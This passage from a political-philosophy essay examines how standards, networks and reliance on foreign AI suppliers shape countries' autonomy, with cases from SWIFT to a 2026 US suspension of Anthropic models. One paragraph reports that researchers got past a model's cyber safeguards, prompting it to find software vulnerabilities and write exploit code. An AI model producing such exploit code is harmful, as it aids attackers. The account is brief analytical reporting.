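Compatibility between standards reduces the pressure to switch. If, in the example, a translation program preserved half the benefit of sharing a standard when users of X and Y dealt with each other, X would need 70 per cent of users before it became the better choice. If the program preserved 80 per cent of the benefit, nobody would ever gain by leaving Y.

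World trade rules became less malleable in 1995, at least for a country that loses a dispute. Under the earlier agreement, a ruling took effect only if members reached a consensus to adopt it, whereas the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopts rulings unless there is a consensus against them. Nearly every country outside the WTO has still tried to join, since members have better access to each other's markets. Grewal attributes this to network power and cites members' reluctance to agree to further rules as evidence, but they may have just preferred the existing rules to the proposed ones. He suggests letting countries opt out of some rules, perhaps by giving something in return, to try their own policies on matters such as patents.

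Grewal was more troubled by the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which rich countries negotiated among themselves from 1995. They expected to invite poorer countries to join later, one at a time, on terms already settled. Each country could have refused, but refusing would have made it harder to attract capital from the countries that had most of it. The arrangement resembles the unequal terms that Ypi objects to, although no country would have been bound without signing. The negotiations collapsed in 1998 after widespread protests.

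### From Brussels to a phone in Nairobi

Governments can also spread their rules through companies. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explained why firms often follow European Union rules in countries where those rules have no legal force. The EU has a large, rich market that few firms want to leave, along with the expertise and the will to regulate strictly. If a firm finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe, it applies the European rule everywhere.

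Phone chargers show how this happens. In October 2022 the European Parliament voted 602 to 13 to require a common charging port, USB-C, on phones and many other devices. The rule would apply to new phones sold in the EU from the end of 2024. Apple had used its own connector since 2012 and had argued that the rule would hold back innovation. It could have kept that connector outside the EU, but in September 2023 it launched an iPhone with USB-C worldwide. A Kenyan who buys one gets a port that European politicians chose, although Kenyans could not vote for or against them. Bradford also describes foreign governments copying EU rules into their own laws. Saudi Arabia, for instance, made USB-C compulsory from 2025.

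The effect is weaker where a company can easily treat Europe separately. In 2024 Meta decided not to release its new image-reading AI models in the EU, saying that the rules there were too unpredictable. The EU still influenced what Europeans could use, but Meta did not change the product for everyone else.

### Watching and closing the hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe a more aggressive use of networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Newcomers to a network tend to connect where most others already have, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon and chokepoint effects.

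Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between thousands of banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records by subpoena to trace terrorist funds. The public learned of this only in 2006. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. The EU opposed the decision and told European companies not to comply with the sanctions. But in November SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks under American pressure, which made it harder for European governments to carry out their own policy towards Iran.

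Banks had joined SWIFT because other banks used it, as Grewal's theory would predict. The theory does not explain the Treasury's later subpoenas and sanctions, because those are commands. But network power can enable a state to give orders to people who never accepted its authority.

### Who sets the standards for AI?

In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. These "full-stack" packages include chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security software and cloud services, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that groups of companies submitted 78 applications. In November 2026 the department chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free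 Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

The consortia gain quicker decisions on export licences and priority access to federal credit, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The government also planned to use diplomacy to build partnerships with countries that exporters wanted to reach, according to Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025).

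Officials have been open about their aims. William Kimmitt, an under secretary at the U.S. Department of Commerce, hoped that the next generation of the world's AI infrastructure would be "built on American technology, standards, and values". In the department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), he said that America could keep its lead in AI only by exporting to allies. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* mentions another aim, which is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. A country that bought the American package instead would still depend on a foreign supplier.

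Cheap credit could work like the temporary payment in the example. If it persuaded enough countries to adopt American systems, others might follow so that they could work with their neighbours, and the credit could stop. But Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals companies would pursue anyway. If the government mostly approves such deals, the programme will do little to change which systems other countries use.

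China has put more emphasis on international bodies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The government also published an action plan calling for common standards and for helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. A year earlier, the industry ministry had set a target of helping to develop more than 20 international AI standards by 2026.

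Many formal AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Each participating country has one vote. In ISO, a draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The American National Standards Institute runs the AI committee's secretariat, but the committee's first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, so nationality is not a reliable guide to who has influence there.

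Equal votes do not give countries equal influence, because experts write the drafts and many of them work for companies that can afford to send them. A country with few specialists may not see a draft until most of the choices have been made. ISO standards are voluntary, but WTO members must normally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A government may therefore write into law a text that none of its own experts helped to draft.

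Companies set other AI standards without any vote by governments. In November 2024 the American company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside data and software. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation whose eight highest-ranking corporate members were all American. The protocol does well on availability, since anyone can use it free. It is also malleable, but mainly for those with the engineers and standing to get changes accepted.

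### Whose language and whose values?

The Globalist's *Globalization and Cultural Convergence* observes that Europeans and Americans tend to worry about the spread of pop culture, while writers from former colonies and indigenous nations worry more about losing different ways of thinking and living. AI models could affect both, because people increasingly use them for writing and advice.

Yan Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put questions from international surveys of values to five OpenAI models released up to May 2024. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When told to answer as someone from a particular country, the three newest models gave answers closer to the local ones for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. Users can therefore change much of this default,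 but only if they know about it and give the model such an instruction.

Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, some with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort, because the Indians had to correct more of them.

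The study shows a change in short pieces of writing, not in what Indians value. But it supports Guzzini's criticism that Grewal treats people as choosing their standards and neglects habit. An Indian student who accepts a suggested phrase is hardly choosing American culture over her own, even if thousands of such suggestions eventually change how she writes.

Defaults can also cost money. AI models divide text into pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said that a new way of dividing text had cut a sample sentence in Gujarati from 145 tokens to 33. Gujarati speakers who were charged by the token had been paying more than four times as much as necessary for that sentence, and they had to wait for an American company to decide on this welcome improvement.

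### Power without a ruler?

Critics of Grewal's view rightly point out that most people who adopt a common standard gain from it, and that countries that refuse to share standards can harm themselves and others. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one team had used metric units and another had not. Grewal himself thinks much of the convergence on common standards is harmless, but he objects when a standard distributes burdens unfairly or threatens people's identity. Wong, in *Review Essay*, finds it obvious that pressure to conform grows as a standard spreads. That may be so, but it is less obvious that people could have grounds to complain about a standard they adopted themselves.

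The complaint can hold even when a standard benefits its users. As with Hirschman's trading partners, a country that gains a lot from a standard would also lose a lot by leaving it. The complaint can also hold when the standard is as good as the alternatives or better, unlike X in the example. A people might reasonably want to decide how its courts use AI even if a foreign company would have made a better choice, though few peoples would want to vote on the shape of a charging port.

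The reply that nobody rules through standards is true of only some standards. The four questions that separated influence from rule in the cases of Egypt and the CFA franc help to show which. English, for example, affects public decisions. Japan requires secondary schools to teach it, and a country that stopped teaching it would lose far more than English speakers elsewhere would. But nobody directs the language or can use it at will against Japan. Grewal is right that non-native speakers bear most of the burden, and his proposal that others should share it seems fair. It is harder to agree that anyone dominates them, because domination requires someone who could decide to interfere.

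The EU required the change to USB-C, but it was regulating its own market, and the type of charging port matters little to public life in Kenya. A European rule on AI in hospitals would matter more if foreign firms applied it everywhere. Even then, Kenya could write its own rule and enforce it on sales within its borders, though a firm might leave a small market rather than comply.

SWIFT comes closest to rule by outsiders. The American government deliberately used its influence over the network, and made it harder for European governments to pursue a policy they had chosen. European banks could not easily leave SWIFT because the banks they dealt with used it too. The rules and courts that limited what the United States could do were mostly American.

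AI standards fall between English and SWIFT. An open protocol is more like English, because a country can keep using a copy even if it quarrels with the company that wrote the protocol. Shepard reports that the sociologist Manuel Castells calls the ability to set up a network and decide its aims "network-making power", and nobody has it over English any longer. With a full-stack package, the suppliers and their government still have some of it. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can also stop serving a country, whereas no foreign government can stop the Japanese from speaking English. If a country runs its tax office and hospitals on a full-stack package, how hard it is to leave depends on whether it can replace the model without replacing the chips and the cloud service. It could reduce the suppliers' discretion by insisting on parts that work with other companies' products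 and on a contractual right to change the defaults.

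## What an AI leader controls when other countries rely on its systems

An AI leader is a state whose companies supply the most capable AI systems and whose laws bind those companies. In December 2026, the United States best fits this description. It can affect how Canadians use AI without governing Canada, because a ministry in Ottawa that runs on an American model depends on a company that must obey American law. How much power this gives the United States depends on what the ministry gets from abroad.

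### The layers under an AI system

When a clerk in a foreign tax office asks an AI model a question, the question usually goes to a data centre, where chips run the model. The model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that a company adjusted in training. The company may screen the question before the model answers it, and may have changed the model since the clerk last used it.

| Layer | Who can withdraw or change it | How fast | What replacing it involves |
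|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The leader's government, by refusing export licences | At once for new chips, though installed ones keep working | Rewriting software for another maker's chips |
| Data centres and cloud | The provider, or a government with authority over it | Hours or days | Moving data and programs, perhaps for months |
| Model weights | The company, if it has kept them to itself | At once, or never if others have copies | Training a comparable model, which few countries can afford |
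| Access through a company's servers | The company or its government | Hours | Little if another model does the job, more if users must test everything again |
| Updates | The company | Whenever it chooses | Finding someone else to keep the model current |
| Rules built into the model's behaviour | The company, or users who can retrain the model | Days or weeks | Retraining, or choosing a model with other rules |

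Refusing export licences puts pressure on a country slowly, but it can hold up an ambitious project. American controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Nvidia designs most of the world's high-performance AI chips. Customers who switch to AMD or Intel have to rewrite a lot of code and are still buying from American companies. A Counterpoint Research survey of more than 80 countries outside the United States and China, cited in Benzinga's *Nvidia’s Next AI Gold Rush Is Here* (2026), found that about 55 had developed their own language models and that 92 per cent of such models used Nvidia chips.

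What a supplier can take back depends most on who holds the model's weights, or parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on computers they control or rent, and sell only access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its maker's continuing permission. If the maker stops publishing new versions, the downloaded copy will slowly fall behind, but nobody abroad can switch it off unless it runs on a foreign company's cloud.

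### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who would use it to defend computer systems. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

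The government's order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips.

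Anthropic obeyed the order but said it was based on a misunderstanding. When Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this result. If the result is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could get from China. A government told that a powerful model may be helping hackers could still reasonably want to stop it first and investigate afterwards, but that would not explain why the order covered only foreigners.

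On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return worldwide the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to some future models and computing power for testing them. In its announcement, Anthropic offered foreign governments nothing comparable, only a hope that the arrangements might become a template for global coordination.

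Before users got Fable 5 back, Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and those requests then went to an older model. A programmer in Nairobi got a slightly worse tool because of a dispute between an American company and its government. Although she could stop using Fable 5, she had no way to keep the earlier version.

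### What other governments said and did

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said. The European Commission was more critical of the US export controls. Its spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

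The Commission could not settle the matter with Anthropic and had to negotiate with the White House, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes. The order had also cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

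As Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said, hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The model had been out for only three days, so few hospitals can have come to rely on it, and they could go back to the one they had used the week before. The same shutdown order would do far more damage after two years, once a hospital had built its records system around the model and retrained its staff. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by Nolan, said that Europeans had always known about their dependence but "never really felt" it.

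At the G7 summit the following week, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, broader access to advanced models (The National, 2026). This would make access more predictable for those partners, though Washington would presumably choose them. In India, the suspension prompted proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to use open-source models, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026).

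Europe's main plan predated the crisis: on 3 June the Commission had proposed laws to support European chips, cloud services and AI, aiming to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. A supplier can withdraw a model in an evening, so Europe would still need something else to fall back on for most of a decade.

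### Cut-offs through sanctions and licences

On 18 July 2025 the EU placed sanctions on a refinery of Nayara Energy, an Indian company in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49 per cent, according to S&P Global. Microsoft, an American company, responded by suspending Nayara's email and other services. Nayara has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, so the suspension mattered beyond the company.

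Nayara protested that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and petitioned the Delhi High Court. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reports that Microsoft restored everything on 30 July, just before the hearing. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* notes that Nayara had meanwhile turned to Rediff itself, which also sells email services. Nayara had bought its services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, so a court in its own country could hear the case. A European company that lost access to Fable 5 could have sued Anthropic, but no European court could have lifted the American order. The EU's complaint of 2026 is also a little awkward, since its own sanctions had led to Nayara's suspension.

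The facts are less clear at the International Criminal Court. President Trump sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and in May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court. Heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* describes a continuing dispute over who disconnected the account. Techzine reports that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court during the disconnection to keep its services running. Smith's statement could be true even though Khan lost his account, because a court can keep its email service while one official loses access. Even if the court closed the account to protect everyone else's, American sanctions still determined who could use its email.

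A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was aimed at Chinese AI companies that had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires an American licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips overseas. Chip controls can therefore work faster against companies that rent their chips than against those that own them.

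### Buying sovereignty from abroad

Many governments have responded to these risks by paying for "sovereign AI". Sellers use the term for anything from a data centre on national soil to a model trained in the national language. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the sovereign AI offerings of five American companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI) and a selection of smaller firms around the world. By June 2026 they had found 25 countries where Nvidia was leading or supporting construction of "AI factories" (ready-made data centres for AI), and 18 national partnerships run by OpenAI.

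The cloud services fall into three tiers. In the simplest, the American company runs everything but adds controls, such as encryption keys that the customer keeps. In the second, a local operator usually runs the cloud with American technology. In France, for example, the defence company Thales controls a cloud that uses Google's system. In the third, the equipment sits at a secure local site with no connection to the supplier's network, which mostly suits armed forces and intelligence services.

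Keeping data private is easier than keeping a service running. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can demand data from American companies wherever they store it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the company cannot hand over readable data, but it can still end the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an implicit admission that such orders could bind them. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that hosting American services in France would not prevent a cut-off. A disconnected system would probably run the longest, but it would gradually go out of date without updates.

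Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often rearrange a country's dependence on the American companies without ending it, and may even deepen it. Local alternatives also depend on American technology. Sovereign Australia AI relies on Nvidia's chips, and most developers who want a model for their own language still adapt an American open-weight one. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), James Landay, who co-wrote the study, compares the difficulty of switching suppliers to that of changing cable company, but for a whole country's AI. Suppliers can also change their plans, as OpenAI did when it shelved a large data-centre project in Britain that was part of the country's hopes for sovereign AI.

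The study relied on public announcements and did not measure what any country would pay to leave a supplier, so its claim that some products deepen dependence is an informed judgement. Its main advice is that governments should manage their dependence rather than try to eliminate it. This advice suits Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all given money to Stanford HAI. Landay is also a consultant to Google. The study discloses these ties, which make its criticism of the companies' products more believable. Its advice is sensible for most countries anyway, since hardly any could build every layer themselves.

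### What limits the leader

Competition among American suppliers protects a country from a company's decisions but not from the American government's. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so a customer who had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI for more secure access would have gained very little.

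Open-weight models are a better way to reduce this dependence. They come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, from Mistral in France, and from American companies including Nvidia. The best are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. That lag would matter little to a tax office that wants help reading forms and drafting letters. It would matter more to a cybersecurity agency, because attackers may have newer models. The country would still need chips and data centres to run the model, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out. But if it owned them, a foreign government could not withdraw the model within hours. The country would depend mainly on the supply of hardware, and cutting that off takes years to have its full effect.

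American companies also need foreign customers. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that sovereign AI brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. If 25 countries contributed equally, each would provide a little over half of one per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia could lose any one of them without much trouble, but that country might lose its whole AI programme, an imbalance as great as the one in Hirschman's trade example. Countries would have more influence if they acted together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

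The companies' interests did not prevent the June order. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same day, losing its best product everywhere. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, American developers have to expect that the government can suspend their leading products with little warning. The order harmed the United States unusually badly because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans and so cut off both. If companies learn to check nationality reliably, a similar order would not affect American users, and the government would have less reason to lift it quickly.

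Using the power may also weaken it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage its allies to depend on it less. Exercising that control also makes it harder for officials to sell full-stack American AI packages abroad.

Some American politicians worry about dependence in the other direction. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were good, cheap and easy to customize. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. China cannot switch off a copy that an American company runs on its own computers, but the company may have built too much around the model to give it up easily.

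## Can freely chosen dependence wrong a people?

DoorDash chose to adopt a Chinese model, and most governments that rely on American AI also chose to do so. They usually got something better than they could have built themselves. Colonized peoples could complain that nobody had asked them, but it is less clear what a people can complain about once someone has agreed on its behalf.

### The case for buying

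Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, thinks such agreements benefit both sides. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), he pictures a conference where forty governments each promise to build a national cloud and a national AI model. They then pay forty companies to do the same work in markets too small for any of them, and copy last year's breakthrough while American companies make the next one. At $2 billion each, the governments would spend $80 billion on forty second-rate models.

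Helberg's example of sensible dependence is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The United States had no large maker of the radios and base stations these networks need, so American companies bought them from trusted allies and concentrated on the software, cloud services and AI that run over the network. Helberg wants to repeat this through Pax Silica, an American-led group in which one partner might supply computing power, another minerals, and others talent or money. Each country would keep the knowledge that its own firms and institutions gain from using the technology.

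Helberg is right that most countries would waste their money if they tried to build everything. But the United States shut out Huawei, often the cheapest 5G supplier, because it feared what the Chinese government could order the company to do. Congress provided almost $5 billion to help smaller networks remove Chinese equipment. Americans could safely buy from Ericsson and Nokia partly because Sweden and Finland were in no position to threaten them. Few countries can say the same about the United States. When Helberg's essay appeared on 23 June 2026, the American suspension order still barred all foreigners, including allies, from Anthropic's newest models.

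Some duplication is also insurance, like a hospital's emergency generator. This is a reason to have a backup AI system, though not to build forty national champions. Suppose that losing its foreign AI supplier would cost a country $10 billion, and that there is a 2 per cent chance of this each year. The expected loss is $200 million a year (0.02 × $10 billion), so a standby system that prevented it would be worth up to that much each year, even if it were mediocre and sat idle.

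### What the United Nations proposed

Helberg says the United Nations wants every country to have its own computers, data and models, but the plan he attacks is more modest. UN member states had asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, for ways to pay for AI in poorer countries, and he set them out in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He argued that every country needs a "minimum irreducible" capacity, which includes some computing power, data, skilled people and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. He warned that building models from scratch is slow and expensive, and recommended adapting open ones. For the countries with the least, he suggested a little local computing supplemented by cloud services.

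A voluntary fund of $1 billion to $3 billion would help pay for this. UN Geneva (2026) reports that Guterres later gave the target as $3 billion, which he said was less than one per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. Split equally among the 92 countries the UN classes as vulnerable, $3 billion would be about $33 million each, not enough to buy a leading model.

Helberg's reading has some basis. Guterres sorted countries into five tiers, with those that train their own large models at the top, and described how to move from each tier to the next. A proud government might take this as an instruction to move up. But the fund would go mainly to the lowest two tiers, and Guterres also worried about funders duplicating each other's work. The two men seem to disagree more about the risks of being a customer. Guterres fears that countries without any capacity of their own will become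 "merely consumers" of AI designed elsewhere, or suppliers of raw materials for it. Helberg thinks a customer with good partners can go on to invent something new.

### Who agreed, and what did they know?

A country's choice to depend on a foreign supplier differs from a person's choice to buy a phone because a few people make it for everyone else, and they may not have the authority to do so. Under the League of Nations, treaties with weak local rulers counted as the consent of the peoples under its mandates. Britain made Faisal king of Iraq in 1921. The next year he agreed by treaty to follow British advice on important matters that affected Britain's international and financial interests. Faisal wanted more independence than the treaty gave him, but he could hardly refuse the government that had put him on the throne.

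An elected parliament has a better claim to speak for a people, but it can still exceed its authority. Newfoundland governed itself until the Depression, when interest on its debt took up more than half of the government's revenue. In 1933 its legislature asked Britain to suspend self-government, and from 1934 a governor and six commissioners appointed in London ran the country. The prime minister, Frederick Alderdice, had promised before his election to consult the people before any such change, but he did not, so the legislators gave up self-government without a mandate from voters. Voters got a say only in 1948, when they narrowly chose to join Canada.

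A ministry can commit a people to far less than a parliament can. Officials need no special permission to buy paper or an AI model that corrects spelling. But if a decision would normally require a law, such as who qualifies for a pension, a procurement officer should not be able to hand it to a foreign company. Later generations' wishes are harder to take into account because nobody can ask them, and the only way to respect those wishes is to let them reconsider the arrangement.

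Whether consent is valid also depends on why the alternatives are limited. A patient who agrees to the only operation that can save her life has consented, even though she had little choice. Likewise, Newfoundland's debts alone did not make its request invalid. They would have if Britain had caused them in order to take over, just as the patient's consent would be invalid if the surgeon had poisoned her. A supplier that buys up its rivals and then tells customers they are free to go elsewhere is closer to that surgeon, because it Removed the alternatives itself.

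Finally, people need to know what they are agreeing to. Between 1946 and 1958, the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, which it then administered. The islands settled their claims for the damage in an agreement that took effect in 1986, but later argued that they had not been able to see American records of how far the fallout had spread before they settled. The US government found in 2004 that they had no legal right to more compensation. Buyers of AI have a milder version of this problem. They can test a model before they sign, but the supplier may replace it a month later, so they may be agreeing to use a model that neither side has seen yet.

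### Selling one's own freedom

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill discussed the extreme case of chosen dependence, a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. English law would not enforce such a contract, and Mill agreed, although he usually opposed protecting adults from their own choices. He thought we should respect a person's choices out of regard for his freedom, and because his choosing something is evidence that it suits him, or at least that he can bear it. But someone who sells himself gives up every later choice, and Mill wrote that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." If the slave is still working for his master ten years later, this is no evidence that he wants to, since he cannot leave.

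Mill said that the argument does not count against all dependence, because the necessities of life continually require people to accept some limits on their freedom. A country that signs a five-year contract with a foreign AI company has accepted only a limit of this kind. If it renews the contract when it could have left, the renewal is good evidence that the arrangement suits it. The evidence is much weaker if it renews because nobody in the country can run the welfare office any more without the company.

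A people has even less right than a person to sell itself. The man in Mill's example who sells himself into slavery becomes the slave himself, but a parliament that signs away its country's freedom does so mostly on behalf of other people, including some not yet born.

Mill thought people should have some liberty to withdraw from almost all agreements except those about money. But he criticized the Prussian philosopher Wilhelm von Humboldt for making withdrawal too simple by arguing that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by saying so. Mill replied that someone who has encouraged another person to build plans around a promise owes that person something, even if he remains legally free to leave. Similarly, a country that has persuaded a company to build data centres there does not have to remain a customer for ever, but it ought to give the company fair notice and perhaps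 compensation. The company has a similar duty to the patients and pupils who have come to rely on it.

### Tokelau and the Compacts

New Zealand has administered Tokelau, three Pacific atolls with about 1,500 people, since 1926. Tokelau has voted twice on whether to stay dependent or become self-governing in free association with New Zealand, with its own constitution and a treaty between the two. In February 2006, 349 people voted for self-government and 232 against, according to Scoop's *Tokelau Votes To Retain Status Quo*. In October 2007, it won 446 of 692 valid votes, according to UN News' *Tokelau narrowly rejects self-government option in UN-supervised ballot*. Both headlines are misleading, because 60 per cent and then 64 per cent voted for the change. It failed because Tokelau's own assembly, the General Fono, had required a two-thirds majority, which the 2007 vote missed by 16 votes.

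It would be wrong to say either that the people of Tokelau chose to remain dependent or that New Zealand made them. The first result disappointed New Zealand's administrator, Neil Walter. The UN's representative considered the threshold reasonable given what was at stake, according to PacLII's *Tokelau votes to stay with NZ*. A demanding threshold makes sense for a change that people could not easily undo, but it also favours the existing arrangement, and no referendum had ever approved New Zealand's administration. Hooper (2007) notes that the ballot put a single proposition for voters to accept or reject, so they could not vote for full independence or full integration with New Zealand.

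The most important issue for Tokelau now is whether the question stays open. The General Fono revived it in 2022, and RNZ (2025) reported plans for a committee to explain the advantages and disadvantages to voters before a possible third referendum. New Zealand said the decision was Tokelau's. But the Pacific news service PINA (2026) described a harder attitude in New Zealand and doubted that there would be another vote. If New Zealand discouraged one, its claim to be there with Tokelau's permission would be weaker.

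The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau, all larger than Tokelau, have already made the choice that Tokelau nearly made. The United States had administered them for the UN since 1947. They turned down becoming American territories and became sovereign states under treaties called Compacts of Free Association. The United States defends them, gives them money and lets their citizens live and work in the United States. In return, it may block any of their policies that it thinks would interfere with their defence, and may keep other countries' armed forces out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freely Associated States and Issues for Congress* (2024).

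This is chosen dependence on a large scale, and the votes for it were fairly good evidence of what people wanted. Voters in the Marshall Islands and Micronesia approved their Compacts in plebiscites. Palau's constitution required a three-quarters majority to admit nuclear weapons, and from 1983 a majority of voters repeatedly approved its Compact without reaching that figure. In 1992 they lowered the threshold, and the next year about 68 per cent voted in favour. A majority had supported the Compact every time, which weakens the objection that Palauans had to keep voting until they gave the right answer. Palau's threshold had protected them from a new dependence, unlike Tokelau's, which preserved an existing one.

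The terms for leaving are less equal. Under *Title Four* of the original Compact with the Marshall Islands and Micronesia, the United States could withdraw on six months' notice. The islands could also withdraw, but if they did so within the first fifteen years, American defence powers would continue until those years ended. American rights to the missile-testing base on Kwajalein Atoll last until 2066, and the United States may extend them by twenty years. American funding, by contrast, runs out every fifteen or twenty years. So when the islands negotiate for more money, they have already given up much of what the United States wants.

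They also depend on a legislature they do not elect. Palau agreed on a new aid package with the American government in 2010, but Congress did not authorize the full amount until 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Compacts of Free Association* (2025). The current agreements promise the three countries about $6.5 billion over twenty years. Ending a Compact would put such money at risk, along with the right of tens of thousands of islanders to live in the United States. That right benefits the people who use it but may harm the communities they leave. Micronesia's population fell by 26 per cent between the 2010 and 2023 censuses, according to *Compacts of Free Association* (2026), a study by the GAO, the American government's auditors.

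None of this shows that the Compacts wrong the islanders. They knew roughly what they were giving up, they had turned down other offers, and they govern themselves in most matters. But the consent their grandparents gave in 1983 justifies less each year if leaving becomes harder, and whether the islanders would consent now matters more.

### Ten million people and a foreign model

Imagine a country whose elected government uses a foreign AI model to decide welfare claims, tutor schoolchildren and schedule court hearings. Parliament approved a ten-year contract after an open debate. The model is reliable and its maker means well. The maker also sets the rules the model follows where the country's laws don't specify what to do.

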